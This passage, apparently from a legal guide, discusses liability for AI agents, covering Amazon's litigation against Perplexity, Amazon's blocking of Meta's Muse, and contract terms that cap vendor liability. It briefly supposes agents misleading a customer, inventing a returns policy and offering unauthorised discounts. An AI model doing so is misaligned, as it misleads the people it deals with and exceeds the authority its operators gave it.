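The appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The agent takes screenshots of pages on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the agent as a tool, and that Perplexity probably was not. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals.

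The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's objection. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

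Amazon then relied more on its contracts. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint in which Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told users that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. It objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

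At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

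The August ruling offers Tarnbeck little protection. When its agent files a warranty claim, Tarnbeck is the user, and on the court's reasoning the user is the one accessing the manufacturer's portal. If the manufacturer prohibits automated visits, Tarnbeck could breach the portal's terms and lose its account. Who runs the browser also matters. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* suggests that a case could turn out differently if the provider's own servers contacted the website or the provider controlled the login. Both may well be true of a browser that a vendor hosts in the cloud.

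### How contracts divide responsibility

The dairy has a contract with Tarnbeck but not with the company that made the model. If the agent misleads the dairy, the dairy will normally make a claim against Tarnbeck, which can then try to recover its loss from its suppliers.

Suppliers' standard terms give customers limited room to recover losses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms gave no warranty that the model's output would be accurate. They generally capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, though both companies promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims. Salesforce's main agreement also used a twelve-month cap. Anthropic's terms made the customer responsible for deciding where a person should review the output. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a pump supplier probably can't.

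Suppose Tarnbeck pays its model provider $30 a day. The cap would be about $11,000 (365 × $30). Tarnbeck expects a single disclosure to the wrong customer to cost $20,000, roughly twice that amount.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What Tarnbeck could probably recover |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a returns policy | Tarnbeck, through tests and checks, and partly the model provider | Nothing, because the provider doesn't promise accuracy |
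| The platform accepts a false identity, as in BodySnatcher | The platform | Something, up to the cap |
| The agent's account can read too much | Tarnbeck | Nothing |

Contracts can't settle every claim. Under the GDPR, someone whose data leaks can seek full compensation from any company responsible for the damage, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A supplier may also be directly liable to people outside the contract. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday was liable.

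Tarnbeck can also write terms of sale that, for example, make any discount above 10% valid only after the sales manager confirms it. A business customer who had agreed to those terms would find it harder to insist on a 15% discount the agent offered by mistake. Tarnbeck should keep the version each customer accepted, because a company that, like Air Canada, can't produce its terms may not be able to rely on them.
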